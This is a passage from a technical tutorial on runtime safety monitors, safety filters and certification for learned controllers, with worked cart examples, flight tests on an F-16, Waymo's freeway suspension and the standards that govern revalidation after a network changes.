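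For a more complicated machine, the monitor can compute reachable sets during operation. *An Empirical Analysis* does this for a vehicle. The monitor switches to the fallback if the states the vehicle could soon reach overlap an obstacle or the predicted path of another vehicle. The prediction assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction, so it could be wrong if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can also replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe, so the fallback can itself be a neural network.

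The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds such a rule and retrains the network after it causes a switch to the fallback controller. Retraining may prevent the same mistake, but the engineer has to repeat the tests afterward.

### A pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built this arrangement for two real machines, dividing one chip in each into two isolated parts. The network runs under Linux in one part. The monitor, the fallback and the motor control run in the other, so a crash or cyberattack on the network's side can't directly affect the motors.

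The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from its end. A network with 128 hidden units keeps the pendulum upright, with a conventional linear controller as the fallback. The researchers approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1,

where x contains two angles and two angular speeds, and the matrix P makes the ellipsoid as large as possible within the recoverable set. The value of xᵀPx is zero when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switches to the fallback at 1 but returns control to the network only below 0.1, which keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

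In the published example, a push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network took over again. Nesti and colleagues don't report how often this succeeded. They acknowledge that the monitor should check the predicted next state, but they left this out to save computing time and because the ellipsoid is smaller than the true recoverable set. They never saw a switch come too late. To check the ellipsoid, they sampled its edge in simulation with the model's parameters varied by 5 percent, and found no unrecoverable states. A 5 percent variation would not cover a motor that had lost half its gain.

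The network's command has to arrive within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.976 milliseconds. Since 10,000 control steps last only 40 seconds, longer operation could well produce a late command. The monitor also checks for late commands and can switch to the fallback.

The second machine, a rover, drove a 20-metre corridor course using distances from a laser scanner. As obstacles came closer, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. The rover avoided a wall even when the researchers commanded its top speed of about 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one scan, or 100 milliseconds. They also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover swerved more but finished the course, because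 the monitor slowed it near the walls.

Nesti and colleagues recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they had kept the side safety zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justify the small zones by the network's normal speed limit of 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The network and the monitor also use the same laser scanner, so a scanner fault could mislead both.

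### Changing a command as little as possible

A full switch can interrupt the task when a slight correction would have been enough. A safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. It uses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the cart, h(x) = 0.3 − |x|. If the network proposes the command u_L, the filter sends the command u that solves

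minimise (u − u_L)² subject to h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The condition lets the distance to the edge shrink by at most a share γ in each step, so a cart that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. If some available command always meets the condition, h is called a control barrier function. For many continuous-time plants, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough to filter every command.

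With γ = 0.2, a gain of 1 and a perfect sensor, the condition to the right of the centre becomes u ≥ 0.3x − 0.06. At 25 centimetres, the network's normal command of 0.075 passes unchanged. If a fault reduces the command to zero, the filter raises it to 0.015, and the cart moves to 26 centimetres. At 30 centimetres the minimum command is 0.03, just enough to hold the cart in place, so the cart would stay within its limit even if the network always returned zero.

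This guarantee depends on the plant model. If the true gain is 0.5 but the filter assumes 1, each correction moves the cart half as far as intended. At that gain, a cart that starts at 25 centimetres crosses the limit at step 4 if the network returns zero. The nominal sensor offset also makes the filter fail at the left end of the track, where a cart at 30 centimetres appears to be at 25 and the filter allows a command too weak to hold it. An engineer can require the condition to hold for every gain and offset in a stated range, but the filter then interferes more. For example, covering gains down to 0.4 raises the minimum command at 30 centimetres from 0.03 to 0.075, even when the motor is new.

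The motor must also be strong enough. If the largest possible command were 0.02, no command would meet the original condition beyond 26.7 centimetres. The engineer would have to shrink the safe set to 20 centimetres on either side, the same limit as for the backup motor.

### Flight tests on an F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands, but the filter could supervise a learned controller in the same way. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest margin in this prediction, h, determines how much of the backup command to mix in:

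command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how sharply the backup takes over. Far from every limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has nearly full control. When h reaches zero, the backup has full control. Blending is faster than solving the optimisation problem for such a complex model, though it doesn't necessarily make the smallest possible change.

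Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 test points, over five flights, with the pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another, the pilot requested far more than the permitted 4 g. Guardrails capped the command, but the measured load still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The simplified plant model had predicted no overshoot, so the engineer should set the cap somewhat below the true limit. Fourteen successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent, even if the tests had been independent and representative of normal flying.

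Safety filters may act much more often than an emergency system would. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one mission without a safety shield and in 19 of 36 with one. Over 180 shielded missions of several kinds, the shield's barrier rule was active for an average of 13 seconds per mission. An assessor should therefore test the controller and shield together as one system.

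### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A filter also needs to know the machine's state. If a network estimates that state from camera images, an unfamiliar image can lead the filter to approve a dangerous command. One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure their distance from the training data:

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)),

where y is the current input, μ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. This Mahalanobis distance takes into account which measurements normally change together. For example, suppose two sensors both measure the cart's position, each with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and a correlation of 0.98. If both readings are 5 centimetres above their mean, d is 1.0. If one is 5 centimetres above and the other 5 centimetres below, d is 10, although each reading is ordinary by itself.

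For images, engineers often calculate the distance using the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. They can also train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. Nesti and colleagues mention monitors of this kind but leave them to future work.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a newly painted wall, and miss a serious fault that produces familiar readings. When the cart's gain falls to 0.5, for example, the cart comes to rest 15 centimetres from the centre, a position that also occurs in normal operation. A monitor that checks each reading separately would not detect this fault, so the engineer also needs to monitor the plant.

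### Estimating the motor's gain

The software knows each command u and the readings y before and after it, so it can estimate the cart's gain from recent motion. The obvious formula is

b ≈ (1.1y − next y)/u.

This gives 1.04 for the first step of the nominal run, but 0.33 once the cart has settled. In fact, it gives 0.33 for any true gain from 0.4 to 1.2, because a settled cart's reading stays constant and its command is always 0.3 times that reading. A monitor that used this formula would reject a new motor. The error comes from the sensor offset, which adds 0.1e to the numerator. Subtracting two consecutive steps cancels it:

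b ≈ [(1.1y₀ − y₁) − (1.1y₁ − y₂)]/(u₀ − u₁).

The first three readings of the nominal run are 0.300, 0.205 and 0.159, and the commands are 0.120 and 0.0615. The formula gives 0.0585/0.0585 = 1.00, the correct gain.

The estimate is accurate only while the commands are changing. With a random error of 1 millimetre in each reading, the standard error is 0.044 in this example, but it would be 0.26 if the two commands differed by only 0.01. The software can improve the estimate by combining many steps or making small test movements.

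If the monitor switches when the estimated gain falls below 0.6, it leaves a margin of 0.2 for estimation error before the failure boundary at 0.4. With the backup motor as the fallback, the margin is only 0.16, because at a gain of 0.44 the cart already rests 20 centimetres from the centre, at the edge of the recoverable set. Both margins hold only if the sensor offset stays at 5 centimetres. If the offset grows to 15 centimetres, the failure boundary rises to a gain of 0.67 and the cart can fail before the monitor switches, so the monitor has to track the offset as well.

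### The cost of false alarms

With a higher threshold, the monitor catches more failing motors but also rejects more healthy ones. The figures in the table hold if the estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and the monitor checks it 20 times per second.

| Switch below | Chance that one check misses a gain of 0.4 | False alarms per hour with a gain of 1 | Share of the fleet with a lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|
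| 0.5 | 16% | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.13% | 97 | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.003% | 1,600 | 16% |

At 20 checks per second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means 12 false alarms a minute. Each one switches the machine to a less capable controller or stops it, and an unnecessary stop can be dangerous on a busy road. Operators may also start ignoring the alarms or turn the monitor off.

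If the errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from 12 a minute to about one every 14 hours. In practice, consecutive estimates share some of the same readings, so false alarms would be more frequent. The rule also delays a justified switch to the fallback controller by a tenth of a second, and the recoverable set has to allow for this delay.

The fallback's own reliability matters too. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor eventually hands 2.3 percent of the fleet to the backup motor, 17 times as many carts as would have failed without it. Suppose the backup motor fails in 1 percent of those carts, and the monitor misses 2 percent of the carts with gains below 0.4. The overall failure probability is then about

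0.0228 × 0.01 + 0.00135 × 0.02 = 0.00025,

about a fifth of the original 0.00135. Most of the remaining failures come from the backup motor, so improving the monitor would help little. The calculation also assumes separate causes, but a flat battery could disable both motors at once.

### Restricting where the machine may operate

Run-time protection covers only the requirements its designers built into it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated vehicles with faulty high-level commands and found that vehicle-level protection was not enough to keep the mission correct. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still drive into a restricted zone.

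If engineers can't protect a system under some condition, they can avoid operating it under that condition. In the fleet with regular replacement, retiring the oldest tenth of the carts lowers the failure probability from 0.0049 to 0.0030 without changing the controller.

In November 2026, Waymo restricted where its driverless taxis carry passengers. On 5 November, three of them drove into a construction closure on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

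Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes cars entering construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures, but on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. The company suspended freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. By 30 November it still had no permanent remedy, and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim.

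Restricting operation works only if the system can reliably detect when the restriction applies. A rule against entering construction zones would depend on the car recognising them, which was one of the abilities in doubt. Freeways are marked on a map, so a blanket ban on them is much easier to enforce, but it rules out many trips that would have been safe.

The incidents alone don't show which component of the driving system was sensitive. According to the July filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better recognition would address only the first cause. To separate the two, an engineer could replay the incidents in simulation and give the planning software the zone's correct location. If the simulated car still entered the zone, recognition could not be the only problem.

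## What certifiers ask for, and what to repeat after a change

An engineer who has bounded a controller's sensitivity still has to convince an assessor that the machine is safe enough to use. As of December 2026, the main published standards and laws specify which properties to examine, but none sets a numerical limit on sensitivity. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, has to choose and justify a limit.

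### Aircraft

In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning (Concept Paper Issue 02), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to analyse the stability of the training process, including the effects of replaced data points, labelling errors and random starting weights. Applicants should also verify that the trained model's output is stable under small input changes, such as sensor noise, throughout its operational design domain (the conditions it is meant to work in). They then repeat this check on the version that will run on the aircraft. A separate robustness test covers unfamiliar inputs, deliberately misleading inputs, and adverse conditions such as snow and fog.

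These objectives describe kinds of tests but don't set numerical limits. For example, applicants should specify their own limit on how far the deployed model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Stable outputs don't show that the closed loop works, since a network that always returns zero would pass the stability check. Applicants need other tests to detect such a failure, such as the ones EASA requests with the model connected to its sensors and the rest of its subsystem.

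Issue 02 covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present. The comment period closed on 12 August.

EASA is also turning its guidance into formal specifications. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

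The aviation industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European partner EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, including gaps in the standard, is due in June 2027, so developers of controllers trained by trial and error may have to wait longer for detailed guidance.

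### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, for example because a camera system misreads glare. Developers define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and validation targets to show whether those criteria are met. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety-related AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then gather evidence that the component meets its requirements. Under both documents, developers set the limits on sensitivity themselves.

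### The neural-network standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is closest to the methods an engineer uses to measure sensitivity. Part 2, published in August 2023, covers formal proofs (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical tests and was still a draft in February 2026, when BSI issued it for comment as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

The Part 3 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes several measures, including the drop in performance under a change, the share of tests failed, and the probability of violating a robustness property. Developers must set thresholds before the assessment, so that they cannot choose limits to fit the results. They must also test meaningful combinations of changes. An engineer who missed the cart's nearest failure by varying only one factor at a time would not meet that requirement.

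One measure in the draft estimates a local Lipschitz constant as CLEVER does. ISO/IEC recommends using this measure only to compare networks, which is sensible because such an estimate isn't a bound.

The drafts of the two parts use "sensitivity" differently. In a draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC (2022) defined it as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. The Part 3 draft describes it as the ability to produce outputs within a certain neighbourhood when the inputs vary. High sensitivity therefore means large changes in output under the first definition and small ones under the second. Both definitions concern the network alone, and the drafts cover the closed loop under "reachability". EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) included work on aligning EASA's robustness definitions with this series.

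### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no threshold for accuracy or robustness.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). National Law Review lists critical infrastructure in the first group, and medical devices and machinery in the second. The AI Act's requirements apply to aircraft and road vehicles through their own safety laws. In NPA 2025-07, EASA responds to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

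A planned European standard, prEN 18229-2, may define "appropriate" more specifically. The *Robustness guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, describes it as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

| Document | Status | Measure | Numerical limit |
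|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Names kinds of stability and robustness test | Applicant chooses |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | Not final | Not final |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Not final | Not final |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
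| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published August 2023 | Names properties to prove | Developer chooses |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, December 2025 | Names several | Developer chooses before testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider states accuracy metrics | "Appropriate" level |

### Joining the evidence in an assurance argument

Because the limits are left open, the applicant needs an assurance argument. This is a structured case that starts from a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the factory claims that at most 0.3 percent of its carts will leave the track. It could argue as follows:

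1. Maintenance records show that the sensor offset stays at 5 centimetres and that motor gains have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2.
2. Sensitivity measurements across the range of gains show that the cart's error grows as the motor weakens, and that the cart reaches its limit at a gain of 0.4.
3. A proof shows that a cart with any gain from 0.4 to 2 stays on the track.
4. About 0.135 percent of gains are below 0.4 and almost none are above 2, so the failure probability is at most 0.00135.
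5. A monitor hands carts with weak motors to a fallback controller, in case an earlier step is wrong.
6. Technicians keep measuring gains and offsets in the field, and the factory reviews the argument if the distribution changes.

The proof in the third step requires checking only a few positions at gains of 0.4 and 2. At a fixed gain, the next position is a piecewise linear function of the current one, so its extremes occur at the ends of the track or at a kink. At a fixed current position, the next position changes linearly with the gain, so its extremes occur at the lowest or highest gain. In every case, the next position is within 30 centimetres of the centre.

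Real arguments have more branches, and their parts must agree. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that engineers must carefully define how much uncertainty they accept in a trained model and make that level consistent with the other components. In the cart, for example, the monitor's threshold depends on the gain at which the network fails.

### The weakest link

An assessor should test the first step most carefully, because the others depend on it and can't correct an error in it. If the standard deviation of the gains is really 0.25, the proof is still valid, but the failure probability rises to 0.82 percent, well above the claim. The monitor only partly guards against such mistakes, because its threshold also depends on the offset staying at 5 centimetres.

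The assessor can check the distribution without waiting for failures. If the factory's figures are right, a random sample of 200 motors from the field should contain, on average, only 0.3 motors with a gain below 0.4, which is too few to test the claim, but 4.6 with a gain below 0.6. If the assessor finds 12 below 0.6, the factory's distribution is probably wrong, because 12 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one sample in 400. If the mean is still 1, finding 12 implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 and a failure probability of about 1 percent, seven times the factory's figure.

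The sample must include the oldest carts and those that technicians have withdrawn for repair, because they have most of the weak motors. Rueß and Burton point out that an operating environment can change after the design is finished, so the assessor should also look for conditions missing from the records.

### When a new network has the same average score

An assurance argument applies to one particular controller, but companies often change their controllers. They may retrain the network, fine-tune it on field data, compress it or move it to a new chip. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining can improve performance but raises new certification questions.

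The new network may have the same average success rate as the old one and still fail in different situations. If each network fails 35 of the same 500 trials, the number of changed results can range from 0, if they fail the same trials, to 70 (14 percent), if they have no failures in common. An engineer should therefore report both averages, how many trials changed from success to failure, and under what conditions.

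An ordinary test can miss large differences between controllers, as it did with Xu and Tran's two pendulum controllers, which both worked in simulation, and the two models with equal standard scores in LIBERO-MOR. Those controllers differed in more than their random seed, so two training runs of one model might differ less.

The fine-tuning that helped OpenVLA-OFT with a repositioned camera made almost no difference to its results with a calibration fault. A company that fine-tunes a controller to fix one weakness should not assume that its other weaknesses have improved too.

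If the engineer trains several networks from different random seeds and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will tend to overstate the network's true success rate. Suppose ten networks all have a true success rate of 93 percent, and the engineer tests each on 500 independent trials. The best of the ten will score about 94.8 percent on average, just by luck. The engineer should therefore test the chosen network again on new trials. EASA likewise warns that changing a model in response to its test results may make the test data unusable for the next check.

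Testing several seeds also shows how repeatable the training is. Even if ten networks trained with different seeds all meet the requirement, up to 26 percent of future networks from the same process could break it, at 95 percent confidence. That is weak support for approving a training process in advance, so it is safer to approve one fixed set of weights.

### How much a replacement can change the cart

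If the engineer can bound the difference between two networks, some of the old evidence still applies. Let η be the largest difference between their commands for the same reading, anywhere in the operating range. For the cart, η is in metres per step, like the command.

Imagine two carts that start together with the same motor and sensor, one controlled by the old network and one by the new. With b = 1, the difference between the networks acts as a disturbance of at most η per step in a loop that contracts with c = 0.8. By the contraction formula, the carts can never be farther apart than

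η/(1 − 0.8) = 5η.

With η = 0.01, the new cart might come to rest 12.5 centimetres from the centre instead of 7.5. It would still be well inside its limit.

Weak motors are affected more. For a gain of b, the greatest possible distance between the carts is bη/(0.3b − 0.1), which is 10 centimetres at half gain. Adding this to the old resting distance and setting the total to 0.3 gives the new failure boundary:

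b = 0.03/(0.075 − η).

| Largest command difference η | Worst resting distance at b = 1 | Worst failure boundary | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 cm | b = 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.00135 |
| 0.005 | 10.0 cm | b = 0.43 | 2.86 | 0.0021 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 cm | b = 0.46 | 2.69 | 0.0036 |
| 0.02 | 17.5 cm | b = 0.55 | 2.27 | 0.0115 |

With η = 0.01, the failure probability could be 2.6 times as high, and the factory could no longer support its claim of 0.3 percent. The largest acceptable η is about 0.0084. EASA asks applicants to specify a tolerance between the trained and deployed models, and the engineer could use this value.

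To bound η, the engineer can compare the two networks at 701 readings, spaced 1 millimetre apart from −0.35 to 0.35 metres. Every reading in this range is within half a millimetre of one of these points. If both networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.9, their difference can grow by at most (0.9 + 0.9) × 0.0005 = 0.0009 over that distance. So if the largest measured difference is 0.007, η is at most 0.0079. For networks with more inputs, a verifier can bound the difference by treating the two networks as one network whose output is π_new(y) − π_old(y).

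### Lower precision and smaller networks

Numerical precision is a simple case because the engineer can calculate its effect directly. Suppose a cheaper chip rounds the cart's weights to the nearest eighth, so 0.3 becomes 0.25 and 0.6 becomes 0.625. With a new motor, this rounding moves the cart's resting place from 7.5 to 8.3 centimetres from the centre, which a quick test could easily miss.

The failure boundary moves from a gain of 0.40 to 0.48, and the failure probability rises from 0.00135 to 0.0047. A test of 500 carts from the fleet would average 0.7 failures before the change and 2.3 after it, too few to detect the difference reliably. Rounding to the nearest 1/128 instead would raise the failure probability only to about 0.00145.

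The calculation with η can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the engineer compresses the network by removing the two units that switch on beyond ±0.25. At a reading of 0.35 the command falls by 0.06, so η is 0.06 and the calculation gives a worst resting distance at b = 1 of 37.5 centimetres, which is outside the track. But with an offset of 5 centimetres, the smaller network, like the original, keeps the cart on the track at every gain from 0.4 to 2. The two networks differ only for readings beyond ±0.25, and a cart that stays on the track never comes to rest at such a reading. A large η is therefore a reason to test the new network directly, but isn't enough to reject it.

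### New hardware

A new chip can change a controller's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods includes this effect in the checks for deployment.

Such differences die out on the cart but grow in a chaotic loop. If they double every 4 steps, as small changes did with one of the simulated humanoid controllers, a difference of one ten-millionth reaches 0.1 after about 80 steps. Two correct implementations can then produce completely different movements, so the engineer should compare the requirement margins of many runs on each chip instead of expecting individual runs to match. The limit of 5η doesn't apply to a chaotic loop, because it relies on the loop shrinking differences.

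Even if the new chip calculates exactly the same commands, so η is zero, the cart can fail if those commands arrive late. With a delay of one step, a cart that starts at 28 centimetres moves to 30.8, off the track, before the first command arrives. With a delay of two steps, the cart in the nominal run also fails, because it drifts from 25 centimetres to 30.25. Equivalence tests on stored inputs would miss these delays, so the engineer has to measure response times on the new chip under full load.

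### What to keep and what to repeat

| Evidence for the old controller | After a change of network |
|---|---|
| Field records of gains and offsets | Keep, unless the new commands wear the machine differently |
| Comparison of the plant model with the real machine | Keep, if the new commands stay in the range it covered |
| Lipschitz constant of the network | Recalculate |
| Closed-loop error limit and failure boundary | Keep, with an allowance for η |
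| Proof of safety | Keep if it has room for η, otherwise repeat |
| Successful test runs | Keep those with enough margin, repeat the rest |
| Known failures | Repeat |
| Monitor thresholds | Recalculate |
| Detector based on the network's internal activations | Refit and test again |
| Verification of an independent fallback controller | Keep |

The Lipschitz constant has to be recalculated because a small η does not limit the slope. If the new command swings from 0.01 above the old one to 0.01 below it as the sensor reading changes by a millimetre, η is only 0.01 but the slope is about 20. The cart's position stays within the calculated limit, but slight sensor noise could wear out the motor.

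A change to the controller may invalidate a safety proof even if the machine remains safe. In the earlier reachability proof for gains from 0.8 to 1.2, the limit after one step was 9.8 centimetres, within the starting range of 10. At a gain of 0.8, a command difference of η adds 0.8η to that limit, so the proof holds only if η is at most 0.0025. With η = 0.01, the engineer would have to prove safety for a wider set.

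After a change of network, an engineer can check each successful run separately to see whether it still counts. With η = 0.01, the new network can reduce a run's margin by at most 5 centimetres if the motor is new, or 10 centimetres if the motor has lost half its gain. A recorded run with more margin than that would also succeed with the new network under the same conditions. If the engineer knows each cart's motor gain, this check can save most of the work of repeating a long zero-failure test.

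The monitor is easy to overlook because its software hasn't changed. With the old network and the backup motor, a cart rested at the edge of the recoverable set at a gain of 0.44, which was 0.16 below the switching threshold of 0.6. With η = 0.01, that gain could rise to 0.57, leaving a margin of 0.03. If the gain estimate has a standard error of 0.1, a single check would miss a cart with a gain of 0.57 39 percent of the time. The engineer would have to raise the threshold and accept more false alarms, or use a stronger backup motor.

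Nobody can yet prove a useful limit on η for a vision-language-action model over all the images a camera might produce. After retraining such a model, the engineer should therefore repeat every closed-loop test that supports the safety claim, under the same conditions as before, and count successes from zero.
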